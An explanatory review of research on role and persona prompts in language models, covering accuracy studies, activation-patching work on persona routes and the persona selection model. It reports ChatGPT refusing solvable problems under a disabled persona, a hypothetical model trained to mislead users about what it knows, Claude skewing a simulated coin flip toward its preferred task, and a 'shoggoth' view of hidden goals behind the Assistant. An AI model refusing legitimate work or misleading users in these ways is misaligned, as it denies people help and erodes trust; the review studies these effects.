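Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* and found no reliable benefit from assigning a role. They tried 162 roles, including 112 occupations and many relationships such as "mother" or "friend". Models from four open families answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy compared with assigning no role, and some reduced it. Roles that matched a question's subject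 beat roles that didn't by only 0.004, or about 4 more correct answers per thousand.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Most MMLU questions test recall more than multi-step reasoning, so a role that gets a model to write out its steps helps less on them.

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether each question has its own best role. Accuracy rose considerably when the role for each question was chosen after checking which roles led to the right answer. But it would rise even if roles acted only as random rewordings of the prompt. If a model guesses on a four-option question, at least one of ten independent attempts will be right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). This study made 162 attempts per question, one for each role, though they were far from independent. Methods that chose the role without knowing the answer did barely better than choosing at random, and with the Qwen model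 they did worse.

Prompts that named the audience, such as "You are talking to a lawyer", scored slightly higher than prompts that named the speaker, such as "You are a lawyer". This doesn't fit well with the idea that an expert role works by giving the model an expert's identity.

A role can also make a model much less accurate. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) assigned 19 demographic personas to four models and tested them on 24 datasets in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower, in relative terms, as "a physically-disabled person" than as "an able-bodied person", and the gap was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. When asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the same model answered that it doesn't. A plain "human" persona made no significant difference, so merely having a persona didn't cause the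 loss.

Refusals to answer made up 58% of the errors under the disabled persona. In these replies the model said it couldn't do the problem because of the disability, although it could solve the same kind of problem under another persona. The remaining errors were ordinary mistakes that didn't mention disability, which are harder for a user to notice. One of the three persona instructions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which invited it to simulate limits, but the stereotype about what those limits were came from the model.

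The effect was weaker in GPT-4-Turbo, where 42% of personas had a significant drop on at least one dataset, compared with 80% in the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. A drop on one dataset is weak evidence of an effect, since each persona was tested on 24 datasets and a few drops would appear by chance. The losses for the disabled persona are much too large and widespread to be due to chance.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, measured how much roles change behavior beyond the effect of any rewording, which the previous three studies did not. They gave seven models a different list of 162 personas and compared the results with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Behavior varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases for every model and all five datasets, which covered both factual questions and questions about values. The meaning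 of a role therefore affects behavior, even if it rarely makes answers more accurate.

### Experts, names and favorite colors

*Principled Personas*, a later study by Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), tested separately whether expert personas help, whether irrelevant details hurt, and whether accuracy follows the expertise the prompt describes. The researchers ran nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks. The tasks contained 21,575 questions, all with answers that software could check.

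Compared with no persona, an expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Because that range includes tasks with no significant difference, it overstates how often personas helped. Llama 3.1 70B improved most often, on 37% of tasks, when the persona was an expert in the question's specific field. With very narrow experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

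Fixed expert personas, such as "an expert in biology", had no significant effect on average across models. Personas that another model, Gemma 2 27B, wrote for each question did produce significant gains, but these can contain hints about how to answer. In the examples that the researchers gave Gemma to imitate, the persona for a question about a pizza's area is an expert in "computing the area of a circle", which names the method. Another example is for a task that tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it remembers. The persona is an expert in applying such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which comes close to telling the model how to pass. Giving models the same hints without the words "You are an expert" would show whether the role contributed anything.

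To test the effect of irrelevant details, the researchers told models only that they had a certain name or favorite color. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. For each task, they compared the worst result among the 12 names or 6 colors with the result without a persona. The difference was statistically significant on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model.

Taking the worst result inflates these figures. Suppose no name or color had any real effect, and each independently had a 2.5% chance of producing a significant drop by luck. The worst of 12 names would then look harmful in 26% of tasks, and the worst of 6 colors in 14%. Chance could therefore explain roughly the low end of the reported range, but not the high end. A separate regression also found that names and colors lowered accuracy on average.

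The third measure compared the order of the personas' scores with the order their descriptions imply. It used Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a broad, a focused and a niche expert should score in ascending order, but the niche expert scores between the other two. Two pairs are right and one is wrong, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. For specialization, τ was not significant in 74% to 88% of tasks. Accuracy followed the expected order more often for education, but mainly in the largest Llama and Gemma models.

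Regressions across all models and tasks give a sense of scale:

| Attribute of the persona | Levels | Gain per level | Implied gain from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education (uneducated to graduate) | 6 | 0.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Match between expertise and task | 3 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Specialization (broad to niche) | 3 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

The figure for matching expertise is the same 0.4 points that Zheng and colleagues found with other questions and mostly other models. This agreement suggests that prompts of the form "You are an expert in X" improve answers very slightly.

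### When style changes the score

The main recent evidence for large gains comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined expert roles with a request to think step by step, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, and reported gains of up to 44 points. In about two-thirds of cases, their role prompts beat both the plain question and the question with "Let's think step by step" added.

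That fraction is less impressive because, for most models, they tried two roles in three positions and reported the best of the six results. If all eight scores (six with roles, two without) differed only by luck, a role prompt would score highest 75% of the time. This comparison is rough because the baselines sometimes differed for real reasons, but scoring highest two-thirds of the time is no evidence of a general benefit.

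The 44-point gain was for Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, where the role raised its score from 23% to 67%. Random guessing among five options gives 20%, and it would be surprising if a model that solved 86% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K without a role did little better than that. A likelier explanation is that the scoring software often misread its answers. The software looked for the first capital letter that could be an option, and a longer or differently arranged reply can put the wrong letter first, such as the "A" that begins a sentence.

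Deliberately unsuitable roles give similar results. As a poet, Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% on AQuA, far below guessing, so it must usually have failed to give an option in a form that the software recognized. GPT-4o-mini fell from 78.7% to 20.1% on AQuA as a poet, but only from 80.6% to 77.8% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. As a politician it scored 79.5% on AQuA, slightly above its best expert role, so its low score as a poet clearly wasn't due to an inability to do algebra. In cases like these, a change in style is recorded as a change in accuracy, and someone would have to read the replies to tell the two apart.

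Khan and colleagues also changed single words in the role, which gives a cleaner comparison. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered scores for all six models on all three benchmarks. Some decline was likely with any replacement word, because they had selected the "expert" prompt for its high score. Comparing the "amateur" prompt with one that used neither word is fairer, since they hadn't selected either prompt for its score, and "amateur" did worse in 17 of those 18 comparisons. As with the math rookie, describing the model as less competent lowers its accuracy fairly consistently.

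### Does a role help only when the model understands it?

To explain the mixed results, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Cognitive Enhancement* that a role helps when the model accurately represents the persona and what such a person knows, and hurts when that representation is wrong. They tested six models on MMLU and MMLU-Redux, a cleaned version covering 30 subjects, using the prompt "You are an expert in the field of" followed by the subject.

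Their main support is that larger models gained more. On MMLU-Redux, the role changed the accuracy of the four Qwen3 models by −0.2, +0.3, +1.2 and +1.8 points as size rose from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The increase on full MMLU is harder to trust. The largest model scored 87.3% in abstract algebra, which a single run on 100 questions can't produce, so its figures must come from a different procedure, such as averaging several runs. Other studies don't show a general trend with size either. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models made better use of personas written for each question, but not of fixed expert roles. Zheng and colleagues found that more roles reduced accuracy in Llama 3 70B than in smaller models.

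Zhuang and colleagues then tried to improve the model's representation of the persona by describing it in more detail. They took the seven MMLU-Redux subjects in which the role had lowered Qwen3-4B's score by at least 4 points and had GPT-5.5 write fuller descriptions. For anatomy, the simple version says only that the model is an expert in the subject. The moderate version lists organ systems that the expert knows, and the rich one adds more topics and skills. If a poor representation of the role had lowered the scores, the added detail should raise them.

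The first three columns of figures below show the change relative to no role. The last column, taken from the same paper's results for full MMLU, shows the change with the simple role and no added information:

| Subject | Simple | Moderate | Rich | Simple, on full MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | −9 | −4 | −4 | −3.0 |
| High school geography | −6 | −3 | −1 | +0.5 |
| College physics | −7 | −4 | 0 | +2.0 |
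| Business ethics | −5 | −1 | +2 | −3.0 |
| Human aging | −4 | 0 | −3 | −3.6 |
| Philosophy | −4 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Professional accounting | −4 | −1 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Average | −5.6 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Richer descriptions appear to remove most of the loss, but most of this improvement seems to have nothing to do with understanding the persona. The researchers picked these subjects because the simple role had done badly in them, which was partly bad luck. Each subject has about 100 questions, so one point is one question. We would therefore expect a second test to show smaller losses even with the same prompt. On full MMLU, the simple role's average loss is 0.8 points, almost the same as with the rich description, and in four of the seven subjects the loss becomes a gain. The two question sets overlap, so this isn't a fully independent test.

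The fuller descriptions are also longer, mention relevant topics and sometimes tell the model to analyze the question carefully. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length. They argue that better cues should have improved scores steadily, whereas the result for human aging went from −4 to 0 and back to −3. But that reversal amounts to about three questions. A useful control would be an equally long description of the wrong expert, such as a geographer for the anatomy questions.

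A deeper problem is that their hypothesis has no measure of understanding separate from accuracy. If a model is judged to have understood the role because its accuracy improved, no result could disprove the hypothesis. Researchers could ask Qwen3-4B what an anatomist knows, score its descriptions, and check whether the scores predict where the role helps. The existing results are compatible with the hypothesis but give it very little support.

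For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Redux, translating the role changed accuracy more than adding it did. The English role raised accuracy by 0.3 points over no role. The Chinese translation lowered it by 1.5 points, and the Malay translation raised it by 1.0. The questions were always in English. Since the translations had the same meaning, these differences suggest that the effect doesn't depend only on the persona.

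### Knowing more, writing differently and pleasing a grader

People who say that a role "improves" an answer may mean that the answer contains more knowledge, that it expresses the same knowledge differently, or that a grader liked it better. In the sealed-tank example, a student may well learn more from an answer that includes the gas law than from one that gives only the result, but the longer answer isn't more accurate.

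A role can't add facts because it doesn't change the model's weights, where training stored what the model knows, and the words "You are a chemist" contain no chemistry. What the role can change is which stored facts the model uses. In a simplified form, where a "reading" is one way to interpret the question:

P(answer | question, role) = Σ P(answer | reading) × P(reading | question, role)

A model's answer depends on how likely it finds each reading of the question, and a role can shift those likelihoods. Suppose someone asks "How big is a mole?" and, without a role, a model treats this as a question about the animal 60% of the time and about the unit of quantity 40% of the time. Under "You are a chemist", the split might become 5% and 95%. The role adds no knowledge about either kind of mole, but it makes the model more likely to give the answer a chemistry student wants. An exam question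 such as "How many atoms are in a mole of carbon-12?" has only one sensible reading, so a role can hardly change how the model interprets it. This may be why expert roles have so little effect on benchmarks, where the questions usually make their subject clear. And if a model learned nothing about a compound's boiling point in training, it can only guess at it under any role.

A role can also affect whether the model uses what it knows, as ChatGPT's refusals when playing a disabled person show. In another example, ChatGPT was asked for the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" and first answered "saznln". With a teacher role, it listed the letters one by one and reached "sann". It could already identify each letter, but it needed the written steps to combine them. Roles usually add no facts, but a long persona description can contain real information. In that case the information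 improves the answer, and it could do so without the persona.

Graders who can't easily check an answer, whether people or models, may also rate it higher because it is confident, well organized, and written in a physicist's vocabulary. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions with checkable answers, so their results don't show whether an expert role improves an essay or a research plan. To separate quality from presentation, an experimenter could rewrite the answers produced with and without the role in one neutral style before grading them. An experimenter could also put the same factual error into an expert-sounding answer and a plain one, then compare how often graders catch it.

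Assigning a role can improve how a response is presented. According to Search Engine Journal's report on a study called PRISM, persona prompts improve tone, formatting and readability, among other things, but somewhat reduce factual accuracy. A user who wants an explanation that a ten-year-old can follow has good reason to assign the role of a primary school teacher.

Any explanation of role prompts therefore has to account for clear changes in style and mostly small changes in accuracy that differ between subjects and models. It also has to explain why "amateur" lowers scores more reliably than "expert" raises them. The character account could explain this if the Assistant already answers about as competently as the model can, since a role would then have much more room to lower accuracy than to raise it. On the tuning account, "amateur" would work as an instruction to do worse, which the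 model follows. The salience account explains the difference less well, because "amateur" is hardly more conspicuous than "expert", but it may more easily explain why mentioning a favorite color lowers accuracy.

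## By what path does a role word reach the answer?

Only attention can carry the effect of a role word from the start of a prompt to the answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) traces the route in a small chat model. According to the paper, the first feed-forward layers build a richer representation of the role word, attention layers in the middle of the network pass it to later positions, and feed-forward layers near the end change the answer. Studies of larger models mostly agree on the middle of this route but not on its beginning.

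### Changing one word

The model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has about a billion parameters and 16 layers. It answered about 14,000 MMLU questions in each of 16 student roles, which were set in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message. Four of the role words named a race or nationality (such as "Asian"), four a color (such as "White"), four were praise (such as "good") and four were criticism (such as "bad"). Each word is a single token, so apart from a switch between "a" and "an", the prompts differed at only one position.

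The prompt also began the reply with "The best answer is", so the model's next token was its answer and it could not write out any reasoning first. The largest accuracy gains from roles came from getting a model to write out its steps, so those gains may depend on a different path.

The role word hardly changed average performance. The model gave the correct answer a probability 0.0027 lower with the critical words than with the praising ones. With so many questions this difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about a quarter of a percentage point. The racial and color words showed no consistent pattern. Individual answers changed more often, though in both directions:

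| First and second persona | Only first correct | Only second correct | First persona's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant, White student | 300 | 246 | 0.38 points |
| Good student, bad student | 272 | 245 | 0.19 points |
| Dumb student, bad student | 237 | 255 | −0.13 points |
| Indian student, Brown student | 203 | 203 | 0 |
| Good student, sharp student | 71 | 72 | −0.01 points |

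Poonia and Jain compared ten such pairs. Only the first pair in the table has an accuracy gap that would pass a 5% significance test, and one such result in ten isn't surprising. Most of the changed answers therefore look like close decisions that a different word happened to tip one way or the other.

The meaning of the word may still affect how many answers change. Replacing "good" with "sharp", which means much the same when said of a student, changed whether the model was right on only 143 questions, while replacing "good" with "bad" did so on 517. But "dumb" and "bad" are also fairly close in meaning, and swapping them changed whether the model was right on 492.

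### Measuring a layer's contribution

For each pair, Poonia and Jain kept only the questions that the first persona answered correctly and the second incorrectly. They ran the second persona's prompt again, replaced the output of one layer with its output under the first persona, and checked how far the model moved back toward the correct answer. They measured this with *logits*, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The measure is

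Δᵣ = [l_correct(patched) − l_correct(unpatched)] − [mean l(patched) − mean l(unpatched)]

where l is a logit and the means cover all four answer options. Suppose A is correct and a patch has these effects on the logits:

| | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Patched | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Then Δᵣ = (2.0 − 2.0) − (1.2 − 1.5) = 0.3. The logit for A hasn't changed, but the model now answers A instead of B because the logits for the other options have fallen. A measure based only on A's logit would have missed this. If a patch raised all four logits by the same amount, Δᵣ would be zero.

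The researchers chose questions where the answer flipped, which gave them an effect to trace but limits what the result applies to. The model was probably close to undecided on many of these questions. A role may work by a different route when it makes a model abandon an answer it was confident about.

### The route in a small model

Feed-forward layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had large effects in all ten pairs. To find out which layers affect the answer directly, Poonia and Jain also swapped each layer's contribution at the end of the residual stream, where no later layer could respond to the change. Only feed-forward layers near the end of the network had an effect there, so the early layers must work through later ones.

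They suspected that the early layers were processing the role word itself, so they patched the feed-forward layers only at that word's position. In the first layer, this had nearly the same effect as patching every position. That result is less informative than it sounds, because only one attention layer could have moved information away from the role word by then, so almost all of the difference between the two runs must still be at that position. The effect fell quickly over the next layers. Patching layers 2 and 3 at every position did matter, so some of the information had probably already moved to other positions.

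The researchers next patched individual attention heads and examined the twelve with the largest effects. Five of them, in layers 9, 10, 11 and 13, consistently attended more to racial words than to the other role words. When the researchers replaced the early feed-forward activations from a racial persona with those from a praising or critical one, this attention dropped sharply. The heads were therefore responding to the early layers' output at that position. This is the best evidence that the two parts of the route are connected. It's less clear that the heads detect race. "Asian", "Indian", "African" and "British" are also capitalized adjectives derived from place names, and the experiment didn't test whether the heads respond the same way to non-racial words of this kind, such as "Alpine".

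Poonia and Jain also argue that some of these layers introduce bias, because patching in activations from the "helpful assistant" improved the answers of the Asian and White students. This doesn't follow, because they had selected questions that the assistant got right and the student got wrong, so a successful patch could only be an improvement. The Asian student also got 227 questions right that the assistant got wrong, and patching the student's activations into the assistant on those would presumably have made the racial persona look helpful. The assistant and student prompts also differed in two words ("helpful assistant" and "Asian student", for example) instead of one, which may be why patching had a larger effect on these pairs.

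### Does the route hold in larger models?

Poonia and Jain repeated the layer patching on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B and found the same main pattern. In Qwen, the first attention layer and the 18th feed-forward layer also had large effects, which Poonia and Jain do not explain.

In the closest test on larger models, *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025), Wang, Qi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B whether a passage was relevant to a search query. The prompt began with the role, for example a "reliable" search assistant that ranks passages "accurately" or a "clumsy" one that ranks them "wrongly". The query and passage came next, followed by the instruction to answer yes or no.

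Patching the residual stream showed that the role's influence was at the role words in the early layers, partly at the instruction in the middle layers, and at the final token, where the model produces its answer, in the late layers. Patching the query or the passage had almost no effect, so the role seems to affect the verdict while barely changing how the model represents the text it is judging. The order was similar in all three models, although the shifts happened at different depths.

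The two studies disagree about the feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues found no notable effect from patching their outputs, whereas the first of these layers was the start of the route in the 1B model. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues express each effect as a share of the total gap between the good and the bad role:

recovery = (patched − bad role) / (good role − bad role)

Each term here is the logit for the correct answer minus the logit for the wrong one. A role that says to rank passages "wrongly" produces a much wider gap than the word "dumb" does, so the same change in logits would look smaller by comparison. Larger models may also spread the computation over more layers, so that no single layer matters much. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

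The evidence for the middle of the path is better, because different methods identify similar layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention head with the strongest effect on the final token was in layer 14, and in Qwen2.5 7B the role's influence began to shift only around layer 20. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared persona directions across layers in the same two models. The directions changed abruptly after a single attention layer, again layer 14 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen, then stayed stable through the final layer.

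In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) intervened directly on the transfer. For every earlier position, a model stores a *key*, which attention uses to judge relevance, and a *value*, which holds the information passed on. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B play a terse emergency-room nurse and explain why a user's sourdough starter had died. As it wrote, they replaced the stored keys and values with those from a run in which it played an anxious coding graduate called Priya.

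Overwriting layers 9 to 20 made the nurse write like Priya, with 15.5 of her typical phrases (such as "oh no") per 100 words. Overwriting layers 1 to 8 produced almost none. This fits the route in the 1B model, because changing what attention reads in the early layers leaves the nurse's own keys and values in place for the middle layers. Overwriting layers 21 to 31 also produced Priya's phrases, but the text became very repetitive.

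The imported keys and values included traces of words Priya had already written, so her style could have carried over without any representation of her character. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a version in which both personas processed identical words, and the middle layers still produced 10.7 of her phrases per 100 words. The experiment covers only one pair of personas, one question and ten short answers per condition. Also, many of Priya's phrases are hesitations such as "um", which a model might produce more often when any intervention disturbs it.

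None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 probably have far more. Size could matter a good deal. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that personas affected two reasoning benchmarks most at 7 billion parameters and had an effect close to noise at 14 billion, while the effect of personas on instruction-following stayed strong.

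### Where do personas separate?

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied at which layer a model's activations begin to differ between personas. They compared statements that fit a persona with statements that don't, for 14 personas based on personality traits, ethical theories and political views. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each, they report large differences only in the last third of the layers.

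The word "only" is too strong. One of their measures is the distance between the centers of the two groups of statements. For agreeableness, this distance rose from 0.4 in layer 1 of Llama 3 8B to 27.6 in the last layer. Activations in the residual stream tend to grow as layers add to them, so some of that increase would appear for almost any distinction. The silhouette score corrects for this by comparing each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score near 0 means the groups overlap, and 1 is the maximum. For agreeableness, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.79, so the groups were already fairly distinct in layer 1.

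The separation also appeared earlier in other measurements. In *DPN-LE* (2026), opposing personality traits formed separate clusters from layer 12 in Llama 3 8B and from layer 14 in Qwen2.5 7B, and moved further apart in deeper layers. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found the highest concentration of persona-related neurons in the middle layers. According to *Many Are My Names* (2026), assigned personas in Gemma 3 4B diverge gradually from the Assistant across the layers.

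These results are compatible with the patching studies, because a difference can start early and grow as later layers add to it. But Cintas and colleagues didn't assign the models roles. They gave them sentences such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much", so the differences could reflect what the sentences are about. The researchers describe their findings as correlations and didn't test whether the activations affect behavior.

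In *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA*, Kang, Yu and Kim (2025) assigned Llama 3 8B the role of a scientist, a "scientific person" or an artist and gave it college-level science questions. They measured each feed-forward neuron's importance by switching it off and recording how much the layer's output changed. They added up these values for each layer and compared the totals with those from runs without a role. Roles lowered the totals in the early layers, and the totals diverged in the late layers, most of all in the final one.

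Kang and colleagues suggest that roles act mainly on knowledge recall and high-level reasoning. Their data give little support for this, because the roles barely changed the model's scores. In biology, Llama 3 8B scored 72.8% as an artist, 72.5% as a scientist and 72.2% with no role. In physics, it did somewhat worse as an artist, scoring 44.1% against 48.4% with no role. The internal differences may have more to do with style, since the model mentioned its role in 67% of its physics answers as an artist. The comparison also lacks a matched control, because the version without a role had no equivalent sentence to replace it.

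GPT-3.5 was much more sensitive to its assigned role. Its physics score fell from 54.3% with no role to 28.2% in the role of an artist, and it declined to answer 40% of the time, often on the grounds that an artist lacks the expertise. This would be a better effect to trace through a network, but outside researchers can't inspect GPT-3.5's activations.

### Can a vector replace the role word?

If the middle layers carry a representation of the role, researchers should be able to add it to the model's activations directly, without a role prompt. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) tests this with 29 roles and seven models. The researchers computed each role's vector as the difference between a model's mean activations on 128 questions that someone in the role might ask and on 128 general requests. They report that adding such a vector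 improves performance in the matching field.

In Qwen-7B-Chat, for example, the mathematician vector raised the math score from 24% to 30% correct, a relative gain of 25%. The starting score is about what guessing among four options would give. The electronics technician vector raised the math score by the same amount, and the chemist and geneticist vectors did nearly as well. The psychologist vector didn't improve the psychology score.

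The gains are also inflated because Potertì and colleagues tried vectors from many layers and token positions, then reported the improvement on the same questions they had used to pick the best one. A fair test would choose the vector using half of the questions and measure its effect on the other half.

It's also doubtful that the vectors represent roles. The chemist vector, for example, comes from questions a chemist might ask, so it may well encode the topic of chemistry rather than the identity of the person answering. When the researchers added each vector that had improved scores and asked the model to explain a meaningless symbol, only 16% of the explanations had anything to do with the intended role. Removing a vector often hurt performance generally. Removing the statistician vector lowered Qwen's politics score from 78% to about 26%, again close to guessing, while removing the mathematician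 vector lowered the model's math score by only about one point.

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, separated roles from topics more carefully. They had a model answer the same 90 questions in each of six roles, with most questions outside the role's field, then subtracted its activations on the same question with no role assigned. The resulting vectors were almost the same from run to run and differed even between a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law.

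Adding a role vector to Qwen2.5 7B raised the share of answers that an AI judge rated as coherent and fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%, while a random vector of equal size made no reliable difference. A written role did about as well overall, but it did clearly better on questions in the role's field, where it scored 80.0% and the vector scored 55.6%. Most of each vector's effect came from the part specific to its role. The part shared by all six role vectors had a much smaller effect. This shared part may be related to the Assistant Axis, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes as the main dimension along which personas differ from the default Assistant.

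Llama 3.1 8B had equally stable vectors, but adding them barely changed its answers. The model may represent a role clearly at that layer without using that representation to produce its answer, or the researchers may have added the vector in the wrong place or at the wrong strength. The problem isn't specific to roles, because a vector for speaking French also failed in Llama. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured only whether answers sounded like the role, so their results don't show that a role vector makes a model more accurate.

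### Why the route doesn't identify the cause

The route that Poonia and Jain found is equally consistent with the character, tuning and salience accounts. The middle layers could be passing on a description of a character, an instruction that the model learned to follow during tuning, or a signal that an unusual word has appeared. Patching copies activations from one run to the other without showing what they represent.

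One result from Wang and colleagues somewhat favors the tuning account. When they patched the role words one at a time, the adverb ("accurately" or "wrongly") had the largest effect, followed by the adjective ("reliable" or "clumsy"). The adjective describes the assistant, while the adverb is closer to an instruction about how to do the task. If the model were mainly simulating a character, we might expect the adjective to matter at least as much. But an assistant that ranks passages wrongly is also a character, and the result comes from a single sentence template.

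A better test would use two prompts that imply the same role in different words, such as "You are a chemist" and a description of someone's day at a laboratory bench that never names the job. If the character account is right, the middle layers should carry much the same information for both prompts, and swapping that information between the two runs should leave the answers nearly unchanged. If the model is instead responding to a familiar phrase, the swap should change the answers.

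## Is the model simulating a character?

Tuned models represent characters internally, and role prompts change those representations. The evidence that a change of character explains a model's behavior is strongest for how the model describes itself, what tone it takes and whether it complies with harmful requests. There is much less evidence that it explains how roles and stakes affect accuracy.

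### From role-play to persona selection

The character account is older than its best-developed version, the persona selection model. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues argued that role-play and simulation are useful ways to think about language models, according to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). When Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model in February 2026, they listed that argument among several earlier ones and did not claim the basic idea as their own. They tried to state it more exactly and to collect the evidence for it.

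They start from the idea that predicting text well requires a model of the people in it. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a base model has to represent what each of them knows and wants.

According to Marks and colleagues, learning to predict text gives a model a range of possible characters, with a probability for each. Later training acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. If developers train the model to give answer y to request x, characters who would answer that way become more probable and the others less. Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the prompt can shift the probabilities again. To predict what a chat model will do in a given situation, we should therefore ask what the Assistant would do there.

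The idea that a language model simulates a character allows for skills the model first learns during tuning, such as the format for calling a software tool. It also allows for lapses in character. For example, when users ask a chat model to repeat the word "company" many times, the output can eventually turn into text that resembles the training data, which no helpful character would write.

### A role prompt as evidence about the speaker

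A simple formula expresses the account for a prompt x, an answer y and possible characters c:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | c, x)

The probability of an answer is the average of the probabilities that each character would give it, weighted by how probable each character is given the prompt. This is the earlier formula for ambiguous questions, with characters in place of readings.

Suppose a model can answer as one of two characters, a careful one who is right 80% of the time and a careless one who is right 50% of the time. If the two are equally likely, the model's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65%. If the prompt then gains a role phrase that is four times as likely to come before the careful character's answers as before the careless one's, Bayes' rule raises the odds on the careful character from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74%.

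If tuning had already made the careful character 95% likely, the same phrase would raise the odds from 19:1 to 76:1. That is a rise from 95% to 98.7%, and accuracy would gain only about 1 point. A phrase with the opposite meaning, four times as likely under the careless character, would then do more harm than the first phrase does good:

| Careful character's starting probability | No phrase | "Expert" phrase | "Amateur" phrase |
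|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.0% | 74.0% (+9.0) | 56.0% (−9.0) |
| 95% | 78.5% | 79.6% (+1.1) | 74.8% (−3.7) |

The second row resembles what researchers found in tuned models, where an "amateur" role lowers scores more reliably than an "expert" role raises them. But the numbers are invented, so the example can only illustrate why gains might shrink after tuning. Newer models also tend to write out their reasoning without being told to, which would remove much of a role's benefit whether or not the model is simulating a character.

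Stated stakes could change either term of the formula. A threat might change p(c | x), the probability of each character, because some kinds of people receive threats more often than others. Or it might change p(y | c, x), the probability of each answer from a given character, if the same character answers differently under pressure. Marks and colleagues mention a possible example of this second effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. They doubt that training rewarded the panic, since it didn't help with the game, and think it more likely that the model was predicting how a person in that position would react.

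The formula holds for any model, so it is not evidence for the account. Probability theory lets us split p(y | x) over any set of alternatives, and a defender of the tuning account could use the same formula and let c stand for learned habits of response. The formula becomes a claim about the world only if researchers can identify the characters without looking at the answers they are supposed to explain, which is why the internal evidence matters.

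### How much of the behavior belongs to the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues say they don't know how completely the Assistant explains what a chat model does, and they describe a range of views. In what they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. In the opposite view, the model is like a shoggoth, a creature from horror fiction, that has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

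The router view falls between these. It holds that tuning adds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. In one example, a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Alice in general and as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then mislead users even though neither character lies. A threat could also trigger a learned switch, in which case we couldn't predict the threat's effect by asking how the Assistant would feel about it.

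One experiment shows that tuning also affects how a model writes the user's lines. Researchers wrote a user message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and cut it off just before the result. One task was a type of probability problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and the other was a request for help with mass poisoning. Claude continued the message with the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time, and with the one that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time. It favored the preferred task across 50 versions of the message, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

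If the model were only predicting what a user would write, the coin should have stayed fair. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into every character the model writes, and that the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. They also report evidence against the strongest form of the shoggoth view. Outside the chat format, tuned models mostly write like base models and show no sign of pursuing goals. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file.

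### Directions for traits and for the Assistant

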